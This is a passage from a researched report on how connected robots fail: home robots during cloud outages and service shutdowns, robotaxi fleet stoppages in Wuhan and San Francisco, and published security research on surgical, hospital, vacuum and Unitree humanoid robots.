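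When the connection fails, NEO cannot do any chore that needs a remote operator. An outage during the hour the owner booked for cleaning the bathroom means the bathroom does not get cleaned, while one at three in the morning may have no effect. The robot also learns nothing from a missed session, because it gets no demonstration.

NEO's simpler skills may still work without a network connection. 1X lists its on-board computer as a Jetson Thor, the chip that matched a data-centre processor in the handover test at Microsoft and Berkeley. The chip is probably fast enough for NEO to fetch a bottle without outside help, but that does not show that 1X designed the software to work offline. robotsinlife's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, an unsigned online compilation, states that NEO has no fully autonomous local mode yet. It is weak evidence, because it also names an older on-board computer than 1X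 does.

NEO has 5G as well as Wi-Fi. If 1X uses the mobile link as a backup, the robot could stay connected to its operator when the home router fails. The mobile link would not help if 1X's own servers were down or too few operators were on duty.

### What a cloud outage takes away

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, disrupted thousands of apps and connected devices. Amazon traced the fault to address-management software that left the network address of a database in Virginia blank, so other programs could not find the database. Full recovery took about 15 hours. AWS's other regions mostly kept running, so a device maker with an independent copy of its service in one of them could have kept its devices working.

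Robot vacuums hardly need the cloud to clean. Most map the rooms, steer and avoid furniture with their own processors, and have a button on the body that starts a clean. iRobot, for example, runs the service behind its Roomba app on Amazon's cloud, but a Roomba can clean without Wi-Fi if someone presses the button. In an outage of this kind, owners of such vacuums could be unable to start a clean from the office, send the robot to a particular room, change a no-go zone or give it a spoken command through Amazon's Alexa, which was itself down for many people. A scheduled clean would go ahead only if the robot stored the schedule itself. This is an inference from how the machines work, and nobody seems to have counted how many vacuums missed a clean that day.

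Robot lawn mowers similarly need a network for some functions but not others. According to Hookii's instructions, the Neomow X can do its daily mowing without a network once the owner has set it up. It needs Wi-Fi or 4G to pair with the app, create or edit a map of the lawn, change the cutting height, install updates and get remote help after an error. An outage would therefore hardly affect routine mowing of a lawn that is already mapped, but it would prevent a new owner from setting up the mower.

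A device without local controls loses more function in an outage, even if it is much simpler than a robot. During the AWS outage, some owners of Eight Sleep's heated and cooled mattress covers could not change the temperature because the app worked only through the company's servers. Eight Sleep later added a mode that lets the phone control the bed directly over Bluetooth.

Pets may depend on automatic feeders while their owners are away. Petlibro, which makes app-controlled feeders, had an outage in August 2026. A feeder that stores its schedule in its own memory needs only a clock, a motor and electricity to serve the next meal. The owner needs the company's server to give an extra portion remotely, change the schedule or check that the pet has eaten. During an outage, the pet may well be fed on time, but an owner on holiday may have to ask a neighbour to check.

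A company's assurance that its devices will work offline is not enough, as an earlier case shows. In February 2020, an outage at Petnet, another feeder maker, lasted about a week. Petnet told customers that feeders that appeared to be offline would still dispense food on schedule, but some owners reported that theirs had not. These accounts could both be true if most feeders kept their stored schedules and others lost them, for instance after a restart. How common the failure was cannot be determined from the number of complaints.

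Memo is now closer to the vacuum cleaner than to NEO in this respect. It should still perform its main function during an outage, but its updates, app and remote help would stop working.

### When the supplier closes the service

Unlike an outage, the closure of a cloud service is permanent. When Neato, a maker of robot vacuums, closed in 2023, its German parent company, Vorwerk, promised to keep the cloud service running for at least five years, but ended it in late 2025. Owners could still start a clean with the button on the robot, roughly what a Roomba owner can do during an outage, but they lost the app, including their cleaning schedules and virtual barriers.

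Embodied, a Californian company, sold a small companion robot called Moxie for about $800 to help children aged five to ten practise social skills. Moxie's body contained motors, a camera and an animated face, but the robot relied on a large language model in the cloud for conversation, its main purpose. In December 2024 Embodied announced that a funding round had fallen through and that it would close. It told owners that Moxie could not perform its main functions without the servers, which might stop within days. Embodied could not promise refunds, even to people who had bought the robot in the previous month. It also gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children.

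Later that month, Embodied said that members of its technical team were working on OpenMoxie, free software that lets an owner run a replacement server on a home computer. Owners first had to install an update that allowed Moxie to connect to the new server, and they had to do this while Embodied's old servers were still running. A robot that was switched off during those weeks could miss the update. Owners also needed the technical skill to set up a server, which many parents of young children presumably lacked.

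OpenMoxie restored conversation but not all of Embodied's service. In its original form, a server at home managed the robot and sent the child's words to a language model at OpenAI, through an account that the parent had to open and pay for. Moxie therefore still depended on the internet and on a company's servers, but the owner now ran the server that linked them to the robot and could switch to another model if OpenAI withdrew.

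Something similar had happened to owners of Jibo, a tabletop social robot that went on sale in 2017 for about $900. The company failed the next year and sold its assets. In March 2019 the robots played a recorded farewell telling owners that the servers would soon be shut down and that Jibo would be able to do less. Five years later, Moxie's makers had much better language models, but their robot had the same dependence on servers.

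Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot that Pollen Robotics and its parent company Hugging Face introduced in 2025, can hold a conversation without using an outside server. One program turns speech into text, a language model generates the reply, and another program speaks it. The cheapest version has no computer of its own, so these programs run on the owner's computer, which can be a laptop. Models that fit on a laptop are usually less capable than the largest cloud models, and the owner has to keep the software working. But a local setup can keep working if a supplier closes its servers, and because the robot's software is open source, other people can continue to maintain it if Pollen Robotics shuts down.

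Running a conversational model on a home computer became practical only recently. In 2017, no language model small enough to do so could hold a free conversation, so Jibo's designers had little choice but to use servers for anything ambitious. They could still have let owners connect the robot to a different server, which required no advance in AI. Embodied gave its customers that option only after it had run out of money.

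### Counting failures at home

Closures are better documented than other failures because a company that shuts its servers has to tell its customers, and the loss affects every robot that needs them. The evidence on weak Wi-Fi and short outages is mostly complaints, which don't show what share of robots failed. If 200 people report on social media that their robot stopped during an outage, that is 2% of owners if the maker has sold 10,000 robots, but only 0.02% if it has sold a million. In either case the true share could be much larger, since some affected owners may not have posted. Makers know how many robots were online and how many lost their connection, but they rarely publish either number.

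They have commercial reasons to be selective. Sunday (2026) raised $165 million in March at a valuation of $1.15 billion, and announced at the same time that it would stop making demos because they are designed to impress. Its chief executive, Tony Zhao, said more specifically that viewers usually don't know how many attempts a robot needed or under what conditions, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). Sunday's July evaluation addresses that criticism for folding, but its autumn figures only partly do, since they include the number of missions but not how many succeeded.

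Some makers do not disclose whether a person is controlling the robot in their videos. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous, one had a partial label and five had none. The site could not check the tenth, from 1X. Token Runner is little known and ten videos are not a representative sample, but anyone can repeat the check. Without a label, viewers cannot tell whether the robot would need a live connection to an operator to do the same thing at home.

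Press coverage adds less independent evidence than the number of articles suggests. humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026) appeared one day after Sunday published its July results, which left no time to test a robot. 周's article on the autumn trial also repeats the company's figures. A Wall Street Journal reporter, by contrast, watched NEO work and could see what it needed help with. A single session with one robot could reveal a dependence on operators, but not how often the connection to them fails.

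A reviewer with one robot could test how much it depends on the network by switching off the router before a task, and again halfway through. The reviewer would record what still works, what the robot does with anything it is holding, and whether it resumes when the connection returns. Repeating the test with the router on but the maker's servers blocked would distinguish the effects of a lost home connection from those of a cloud outage. The rate of failures in ordinary homes is harder to establish because it requires the makers' logs of hours of use, dropped connections, and the tasks each drop interrupted.

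## Fleets that stopped in public places

A fleet of driverless taxis that stops on public roads affects thousands of people who never ordered a ride, whereas a vacuum cleaner that stops during an outage is in the way of only one household. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, had such a fleet stoppage in Wuhan, in central China, on 31 March 2026. It had run cars there without drivers since August 2022.

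### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Traffic and transport officials went out to the cars with Apollo Go staff. Early the next morning, police said that a suspected system failure had caused the stoppage, and that passengers had got out safely and nobody was injured.

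The police statement gave no exact number of cars. Reuters (2026) reported at least 100, a figure from a traffic officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported up to 100, and ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later, reported about 80 to 100. These are probably all rough estimates of the same scene. A summary on Caixin's page puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so most of it apparently did not stop in traffic. The other cars may have been parked or served by a part of the system that still worked.

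Passengers' experiences depended on where the car stopped and whether anyone answered their calls. One man's car stopped just after a corner. The screen displayed instructions to stay inside with his seat belt on and a message that staff would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button, and an agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. He opened the door and walked away. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats his account from another Chinese outlet.

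Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road and that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The app showed the trip as still in progress, and customer service did not pick up. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. According to press reports that ifeng summarised in August, one passenger said the system cut off his SOS calls several times and that he had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

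Police reported no injuries, but Wang mentions online videos in which other vehicles had run into the backs of stopped robotaxis, and ifeng's July article refers to several such crashes. These accounts are consistent with what police reported if the crashes were minor.

| Date in 2026 | Apollo Go in Wuhan |
|---|---|
| 1 April | Customer service confirms that it has suspended rides across the city |
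| 2 April | The city's transport bureau says it is investigating the cause and will publish the findings |
| Late June | The app still lists Wuhan as open, but no car is available |
| Early August | Passengers can again call cars in three outlying districts |
| Mid-November | City officials say Apollo Go is road-testing in one of those districts, to prepare for a return to commercial service in stages |

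The suspension spread well beyond Wuhan. By late June, the service was running again in Shenzhen, Chengdu, Chongqing and Suzhou but not in Nanjing or Hefei (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). In July, San Vicente (2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*) reported that China's robotaxi authorisations were back in force after several months. According to 王, Apollo Go provided 3.2 million rides in the first quarter. Baidu (2026) told investors in August that it had provided about one million fully driverless rides in the second. If both figures count the same kind of ride, the number fell by more than two-thirds.

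Service returned unevenly in August. According to FintecDaily, people in the city's economic development zone completed trips, while some in Caidian district waited a long time without getting a car. It is unclear how much of the service has resumed since. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports both that some areas had gradually reopened and that officials were describing road tests ahead of a commercial restart. The August rides may have been part of a trial.

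### What is known about the cause

The only official finding is the preliminary one of a system failure. FintecDaily reports that by early September Baidu had not published a cause or details of its repairs. In its August statement to investors, Baidu mentioned "regulatory considerations" and a "systematic review" but did not name Wuhan. When it reported its third-quarter results in November, the company claimed an "excellent safety record", according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record…* (2026). Huxiu notes that the robotaxi part of those results did not mention Wuhan. None of this later coverage mentions the findings the transport bureau had promised.

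Press reports mostly blame a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud. ifeng's July article states this as fact but names no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang he thought the same because many cars stopped at once, which points more to the link with the backend than to the driving software. Zhu's opinion is informed, but he is outside the investigation. The passengers' accounts give this explanation some support, since both the recorded voice and the agent on the SOS line mentioned a network fault. The agent may only have been repeating a standard explanation, however.

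A bad software update or a faulty map could also stop many cars at once. FintecDaily mentions that Apollo Go paused its Wuhan service in August 2024 because of a map fault. In that case the connection would be working but delivering wrong data.

A general failure of the city's mobile network seems less likely. At least one SOS call got through, and Lu said that his car moved off the main carriageway after the SOS system responded. Unless emergency calls use a separate link, some cars were still able to exchange messages with Baidu's staff. In that case, the fault would be in Baidu's servers or in the software that connects the cars to them. The cars' logs could settle this by showing whether messages stopped arriving before the cars braked.

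### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Three months earlier, a power cut had stopped robotaxis belonging to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

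Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car sometimes asks a person to confirm its choice before it goes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some waited for an answer in streets that were already jammed. Waymo then paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

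The dark traffic lights made a normally rare request for confirmation common, and the cars stopped because answers ran short, not because the lights directly defeated the driving software. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was small. Smart Cities Dive reported that by January the company was sending all its cars an update that gives them more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

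Waymo blames the scale of the power cut for most of the gridlock. This is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions, but the company has an interest in saying so. The 7,000 crossings show that many cars coped. It is impossible to work out what share of the congestion Waymo's cars caused without knowing how many requests there were, how many cars stopped and how long each one waited.

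Waymo's account does not mention mobile networks. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested that the power cut might also have disabled the wireless links, leaving the cars unable to receive help. He called this speculation. Waymo's later explanation makes a total loss of connection unlikely, because the company describes delayed responses and was able to order its fleet to park. A slow or overloaded network could still have added to the delays.

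Connection problems had stopped robotaxis in San Francisco before. Wired reported in July 2022 that almost 60 cars run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had stopped over a period of about 90 minutes after losing contact with a Cruise server. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the North Beach district. Cruise said a large music festival had used up wireless capacity and delayed its contact with the cars.

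### Why stopping is not always safe

A minimal risk condition is the state a vehicle enters when it cannot safely continue its task. For a single car, stopping is often sensible because a stationary car cannot run anyone over and people have time to find out what is wrong. But the car can still be hit from behind, and a passenger on an elevated ring road may have no safe way to leave.

A stopped robotaxi's effect on traffic depends on how many other cars have stopped. Suppose a road has two lanes in one direction, each able to carry 1,800 cars an hour, and 2,400 cars an hour arrive. If a robotaxi stops in one lane, the other can carry at most 1,800, so the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting in a queue about a kilometre long. An ambulance could avoid the queue by taking a parallel road, but when a fault in a shared service stops a hundred robotaxis across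 the city, that road may be blocked too.

The South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, reports a similar argument from the Chinese technology site 36Kr that a safe stop may be the right response for each car but still endanger the city's traffic when dozens of cars stop at once. Testing one car, however thoroughly, would not reveal this danger. Common-cause failure limits the value of backup servers, and here it also turns a reasonable fallback into a hazard.

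Pulling over to the roadside would avoid much of the harm, and Zhu told Wang that cars should ideally do so. To pull over, a car must sense its surroundings, plan and steer without outside help, and find a free space. A car that has lost only its connection should be able to do this using its own sensors and computer. One whose cameras or driving software have failed may be safer staying where it is. The fallback should therefore depend on what has failed, so the car must be able to distinguish a lost connection from a failed sensor.

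Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the standard that sorts automated vehicles into levels, should set minimum requirements for what counts as a minimal risk condition. The standard reserves level 4 for systems that can reach such a condition without a human driver. If a car waiting for remote help pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks the better label is arguably level 3, at which a person must be ready to take over. A mandatory Chinese standard, which reached its final draft in June 2026, would require cars to handle a lost connection with their own systems.

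Waymo says it paused its service partly to keep emergency vehicles moving, but does not say whether any of its stopped cars had delayed one. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and roads blocked by automated vehicles. Smith adds that firefighters and police in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising robotaxi companies when they deal with stranded cars.

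### When requests for help outrun the staff

A backlog like Waymo's can form quickly. For example, a fleet of 600 robotaxis might have ten remote assistants who each need one minute per request, so together they can answer ten a minute. If each car normally asks for help every two hours, five requests arrive per minute and the assistants are idle half the time. But if the traffic lights go out and each car starts asking every half hour, 20 requests arrive per minute, twice as many as the assistants can answer.

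The backlog grows by ten cars a minute at first, then more slowly, because a car that is already waiting does not send another request. After half an hour, about 190 cars are standing still, and a new request takes 19 minutes to reach an assistant. If the lights stay out, the backlog levels off at 300 cars, half the fleet, each waiting half an hour. If the lights come back after half an hour, the staff need roughly another half hour to clear the backlog.

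Hiring ten more assistants would prevent a lasting backlog, but they would have almost nothing to do on ordinary days. Halving the number of requests would work just as well. Waymo's update reduces requests, and it reaches every car at once. However, cars will cross some dark junctions without a human check that the company once thought prudent. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the assistants used to catch a mistake, which Waymo does not give in its account.

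The order in which staff answer the vehicles' requests also matters. Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If three are stopped in a line, answering the last one doesn't help until those ahead have moved, so first come, first served is a poor rule. Based on problems he has seen elsewhere in the industry, he suggests as one possible explanation that poor queue management may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have.

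Cars that nobody can restart remotely have to wait for a crew to reach them, which takes far longer. If ten crews each take 20 minutes to reach and clear a car, the last of 100 cars waits three hours and 20 minutes. Passengers who phone for help also have to queue. In Wuhan, an Apollo Go agent told City News Service that they knew of no widespread malfunction and could only look into a car if given its number. A help desk that treats each call as a separate breakdown will find it hard to notice a problem affecting the whole fleet.

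### Smaller and slower robots

A 35-kilogram pavement delivery robot moving at 6 km/h has about 50 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 50 km/h has almost 4,000 times as much. If the robot loses its connection, it can stop within a short distance, and nothing heavy is likely to be following it at speed. Two adults can usually lift it out of the way.

The harm a stopped robot causes depends on what it blocks. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a delivery robot on the lowered kerb blocked her way off the road. The lights were about to change. Starship, the robot's maker, paused its trial in Pittsburgh. The robot was waiting to cross and had not suffered a network failure, but a robot that lost its connection there would have blocked her in the same way, probably for longer.

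A lost link has stranded slow robots. In October 2011, Quince, a small tracked robot, was inspecting a damaged reactor building at the Fukushima nuclear plant when its communication cable failed, and its operators had to abandon it on the third floor. Quince hurt nobody, but radiation kept people from walking over to fetch it, whereas they could fetch a delivery robot from a pavement.

Hospitals fall somewhere in between. A delivery cart there moves at walking pace, but it may stop in a lift or a doorway, and a full one may be too heavy for one nurse to push aside. The delay can also do harm if a ward is waiting for medicine or blood on the cart. If a shared server or wireless network fails, hospital staff may have to clear several corridors while also doing the robots' deliveries. In a restaurant, a stalled serving robot mostly means cold food, unless it blocks the way to a fire exit.

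### What incident reports leave out

One well-documented stoppage is enough to prove that a failure mode exists, and the one in Wuhan showed that a fault can stop more than one robotaxi at once. Passengers' reports also reveal problems that a company might not think to test for, such as an app that shows a trip as under way when the car has stopped.

Press reports are much less useful for estimating how often such stoppages happen. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, bases its entry on the Wuhan stoppage on three press reports. Its page on Baidu lists one other incident from Wuhan, a collision with a pedestrian in July 2024. It does not list the several Apollo Go cars that, according to FintecDaily, stopped and held up traffic there that month. Newspapers may not report a short stoppage at night.

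Even a complete list would leave the rate of such stoppages uncertain. If several cars stopped together only twice in about 3.6 years of driverless service in Wuhan, in July 2024 and March 2026, the true rate could be anything from one in 15 years to two a year. The large distances that robotaxi companies publish do not narrow this range much, because cars that depend on the same servers are not independent tests of those servers.

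Company safety figures often leave out stoppages. Baidu reported in August that its driverless cars had averaged one airbag deployment per 14.4 million kilometres. This is useful evidence about serious crashes, but it excludes a car that stops on a ring road for two hours with a frightened passenger inside, because no airbag deploys. Measuring stoppages would require the number of cars in service, the number that stopped in a live lane, how long each one stayed there, and whether they stopped at the same time.

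## Security tests of connected robots

As far as anyone has reported, the outages, stoppages and closures described so far were accidents or business decisions. But strangers can also send a robot commands through the connection its owner uses to control it. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities that allow this by breaking into robots, usually ones they own or have the owner's consent to test.

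An intruder can cause a loss of secrecy, control or service. In a loss of secrecy, the intruder sees or hears what the robot records, such as live video or a floor plan. In a loss of control, the intruder moves the robot or changes its owner's commands. In a loss of service, the owner can no longer use the robot. A hospital would notice a stopped delivery cart within minutes, but someone spying through a vacuum cleaner's camera would want to keep it cleaning normally to avoid detection.

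### Where an outsider can get in

Suppose someone at the office tells a robot vacuum at home to start cleaning. The phone app sends the command to the supplier's server, which checks the account and forwards it over the internet to the home's Wi-Fi. An attacker who steals the app password can do whatever the owner can do, and one who gets past the server's checks may reach other people's robots as well. To reach the Wi-Fi link directly, an attacker usually has to be within a few tens of metres. Many robots also have Bluetooth, which the app uses during setup to give the robot the Wi-Fi password.

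Attackers can also take control of a robot through its update channel, which lets the supplier replace the robot's software. A neighbouring robot of the same make can pass on an attack too, because it has a suitable radio and is within range.

### A surgical robot in the laboratory

The Raven II is a two-armed surgical research robot that a person operates from a console over a network. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) put their own computer on the link between console and robot and used it to drop, delay, reorder or alter messages. They had twenty engineering students move three rubber blocks across a pegboard in a simplified version of an exercise for trainee surgeons.

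The robot's arms still worked when 55% of commands were lost at random, though grasping became difficult. At 90%, the robot was almost unusable. Losing commands in groups of 100 was worse, making the arms jerk even when no more than 20% were missing.

Bonaci and colleagues report that delay made participants take five times as long on average, but the times they print for three participants average 46 seconds without added delay and 310 seconds with it, which suggests a slowdown of nearly seven times. Delay alone may not explain so large an effect. The console sends 1,000 commands a second, the researchers gave each one its own random delay, and the Raven II skips any command that arrives after a later one. If the delays are spread evenly between 100 and 500 ms, only about 6% of commands arrive before all the later ones. The robot would ignore the other 94%, more than the 90% loss that made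 it almost unusable. Jitter on such a link, malicious or not, can therefore do more harm than a long but steady delay.

People coped better with altered commands. Even when the researchers inverted the arms' movements, participants adapted within about a second and a half. All five whose ratings appear in the paper finished the task, and one apparently noticed nothing. Random combinations of changes did cause errors, such as dropped blocks and arms that left the permitted area. The participants were handling rubber blocks, but in surgery a second and a half of wrong movement might damage an artery.

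The researchers could also take full control of the robot from its operator, because it accepted commands without checking who had sent them. They could make surgery impossible by repeatedly triggering the emergency stop, which halts the arms when a command would move them too fast or too far. Removing the stop would prevent this kind of attack but put patients at greater risk in ordinary use.

Encryption, which hides the content of messages, and authentication, which verifies the sender, would have prevented many of these attacks. In the researchers' test, encryption used about 3 megabytes of extra memory and no noticeable processor time, though they measured this on a separate computer between the console and the robot. These methods do less to keep the robot available, because they cannot recover messages that an attacker on the link has delayed or discarded. Researchers still use the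 same robot to study how to detect false commands, for example in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026).

### Counting research robots on the open internet

The Raven II tests show what can happen once an intruder reaches a robot, but not how many robots a stranger can reach. In *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018) searched about 3.7 billion internet addresses for computers running the robot framework ROS. The designers of ROS deliberately left out security, which may be acceptable on a private laboratory network but not on the public internet. Anyone who can connect to a robot's ROS software may be able to read its sensors and send it commands.

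Three searches between December 2017 and January 2018 found 144, 122 and 102 exposed installations. They were in 28 countries, and over 70% were on university or research networks. Most were probably not robots. In the first search, 37 were simulations, another 37 had nothing running, and 19 seemed to have both sensors and moving parts. The later searches found 13 and 12 such robots. Adding the three robot counts would include some robots more than once, because at least 41 installations appeared in every search.

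The figure of 19 is an estimate. The researchers judged each installation only by the names of its data streams, because they did not want to look through a stranger's camera or move a stranger's robot arm without permission. They may also have missed many robots, because each search took seven weekdays and many robots were online for only a few hours or days, and because an ordinary router hides the machines behind it unless someone has changed its settings.

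To check that exposed robots could actually be accessed, the researchers got permission to break into Herb2, a University of Washington robot that its owners had opened to the internet for an important demonstration. From their own campus, they watched through its camera, played sounds on it and moved its neck, though they needed a file from the owners to move the neck.

Two of the exposed robots belonged to DeMarinis and colleagues. They had opened one, a two-armed Baxter, to outside access for a project and then forgot to close it, leaving it exposed for several months. A busy laboratory with less knowledge of robot security can easily make the same mistake. The researchers informed the owners of all the affected robots before publishing.

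Later in 2018, *Aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots* described a second search, with a tool that could scan the whole internet in under five minutes. People still had to check the results by hand to decide which installations were real robots.

Neither count applies to home robots today. A home robot is usually behind a router and starts the connection to its supplier's server, so a search of this kind would miss it. This makes the server the more important thing to test.

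### Hospital robots

Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines and supplies around hospitals and use the lifts by themselves. According to SC Media, a researcher from the hospital security company Cynerio noticed odd network traffic at a customer's hospital that seemed to involve lift and door sensors. The traffic led him to the server that directs the robots. Cynerio (2022) announced five flaws and said that hundreds of hospitals used the robots.

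*Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes flaws in the robots' server that could let someone without an account take control of the robots, obtain sensitive information or stop the service. The agency rated the worst flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

The number of robots an attacker could have reached over the internet is less clear. HealthITSecurity reports that the hospital where Cynerio found the flaws had not connected its robots to the internet, so an intruder would first have had to get onto the hospital's network. Several other US hospitals had connected theirs. The figure of "hundreds of hospitals" therefore refers to those that used the robots, and probably far fewer were open to remote attack.

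Aethon released a corrected version of the server software and checked that firewalls were active at every site. Some hospitals' robots also needed new firmware, the basic software built into a device. CISA knew of no public tool that exploited the flaws.

### Vacuum cleaners that shared a server

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, accidentally found a flaw in the Romo, a vacuum from the drone maker DJI. He wanted to steer his new Romo with a game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). DJI's server accepted his own vacuum's credentials and then gave him access to other people's vacuums.

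A security bug in DJI's ROMO robot vacuums exposed roughly 7,000 devices in 24 countries, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that the exposed data included live camera images, microphone audio and detailed floor plans. The man who gained access could also have controlled the vacuums, according to TechRadar.

DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000. The company says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had already found the problem during a routine review in late January. It made two automatic repairs in February, but DroneXL reported a week after the second that at least one flaw was still open.

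A similar flaw affected many more Shark vacuums. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found that anyone with the digital certificate from one vacuum could command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, reports that tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region within 24 hours, and that about 674,000 vacuums responded to a probe. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says that the researcher took control of only one other vacuum, bought for the test, so the 674,000 is a rough estimate of how many might have accepted commands. SharkNinja, the maker, told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the flaw.

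Both DJI's and SharkNinja's servers checked that a device was genuine but failed to check which robots it was allowed to reach.

### Unitree's humanoids

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of four Unitree models, two humanoids and two robot dogs. One of them is the G1, the humanoid in the HomeBody and HALO experiments. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that someone nearby could gain complete control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, says that Unitree derives the software for all its models from the same code, which helps explain why the flaw affected several of them. The number of robots exposed is not public.

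The two researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped replying in July, and the researchers published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them out.

That month, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) also reported in *Cybersecurity AI* that a G1 sent data on its battery, joints and software to remote servers every five minutes during a ten-minute recording, without notifying its operator. They describe the robot as a tool for covert surveillance, but they could not confirm that any sound or pictures left it. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which works on robot security and so benefits from concern about it. Yet the paper calls the G1's security the most mature its authors had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that others may be less secure. Unitree replied that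 its robots work offline by default and send only basic data when connected, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025).

In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published two ways to take complete control of a G1 EDU, the version for education and research. One of them combined a Bluetooth connection from nearby with a flaw in Unitree's cloud that would help any customer obtain the secret key to someone else's robot (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree had left out the same check as DJI and SharkNinja. Laflamme also showed that one G1 could pass the attack to another, but he tested only two robots in one room.

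An intruder could have used the robot to watch and listen, or switched off its collision detection, which is a serious danger with a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Unitree responded much better this time. The company worked with Laflamme on the repairs and paid him $5,000, and he called the collaboration close to ideal.

### Why server flaws reach further

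A flaw in a supplier's server can expose every robot at once because they all connect to that server. Azdoufal could reach 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries from his own computer. To exploit a Bluetooth flaw in the same vacuums, he would have had to go near thousands of homes.

Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that Unitree installed a remote-access service on its older Go1 robot dogs without telling customers. Anyone who found the service's web page could see where the dogs were and, if a dog was online, watch through its camera without logging in. An intruder could also control the dog if its owner had not changed the default password. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for an outside company's service, and it shut the service down. Makris, who found the flaw with Finisterre, could not tell whether it was deliberate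 or the result of careless design.

A flaw in a local radio link usually puts fewer robots at risk, but an attacker may find it easy to get close to one, since a humanoid in a company's lobby or a robot dog on police patrol meets strangers all day. Modern Robotics describes flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams, that let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator. Spain's cybersecurity agency reported no fix for these flaws.

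Distance protects robots less when they can infect each other. How far an infection spreads depends mostly on how many vulnerable robots come within range of each other. One intrusion into a warehouse with thirty G1 robots could reach all of them, whereas a single G1 in a house has no other robot to infect. If each infected robot passes the attack to fewer than one other on average, the spread soon dies out. Fixing the vulnerability in most of a building's robots therefore also gives the rest some protection.

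### Repairs through the same connection

Robots receive most security fixes through the same network connection that exposes them to attack. If a flaw is on the server, the supplier can protect every robot at once without any action by owners. A flaw in the robot's own software requires each robot to install a new version, so robots that stay offline remain vulnerable.

| Flaw | Where the maker repaired it | When |
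|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo: access to other vacuums | DJI's systems, automatically | 8 and 10 February 2026, about two weeks after DJI says it found the flaw |
| Shark: commands to other vacuums | SharkNinja's cloud | 20 July 2026, 20 weeks after the report |
| Unitree G1 EDU: keys to other people's robots | Unitree's cloud | July 2026, within about two months of the report |
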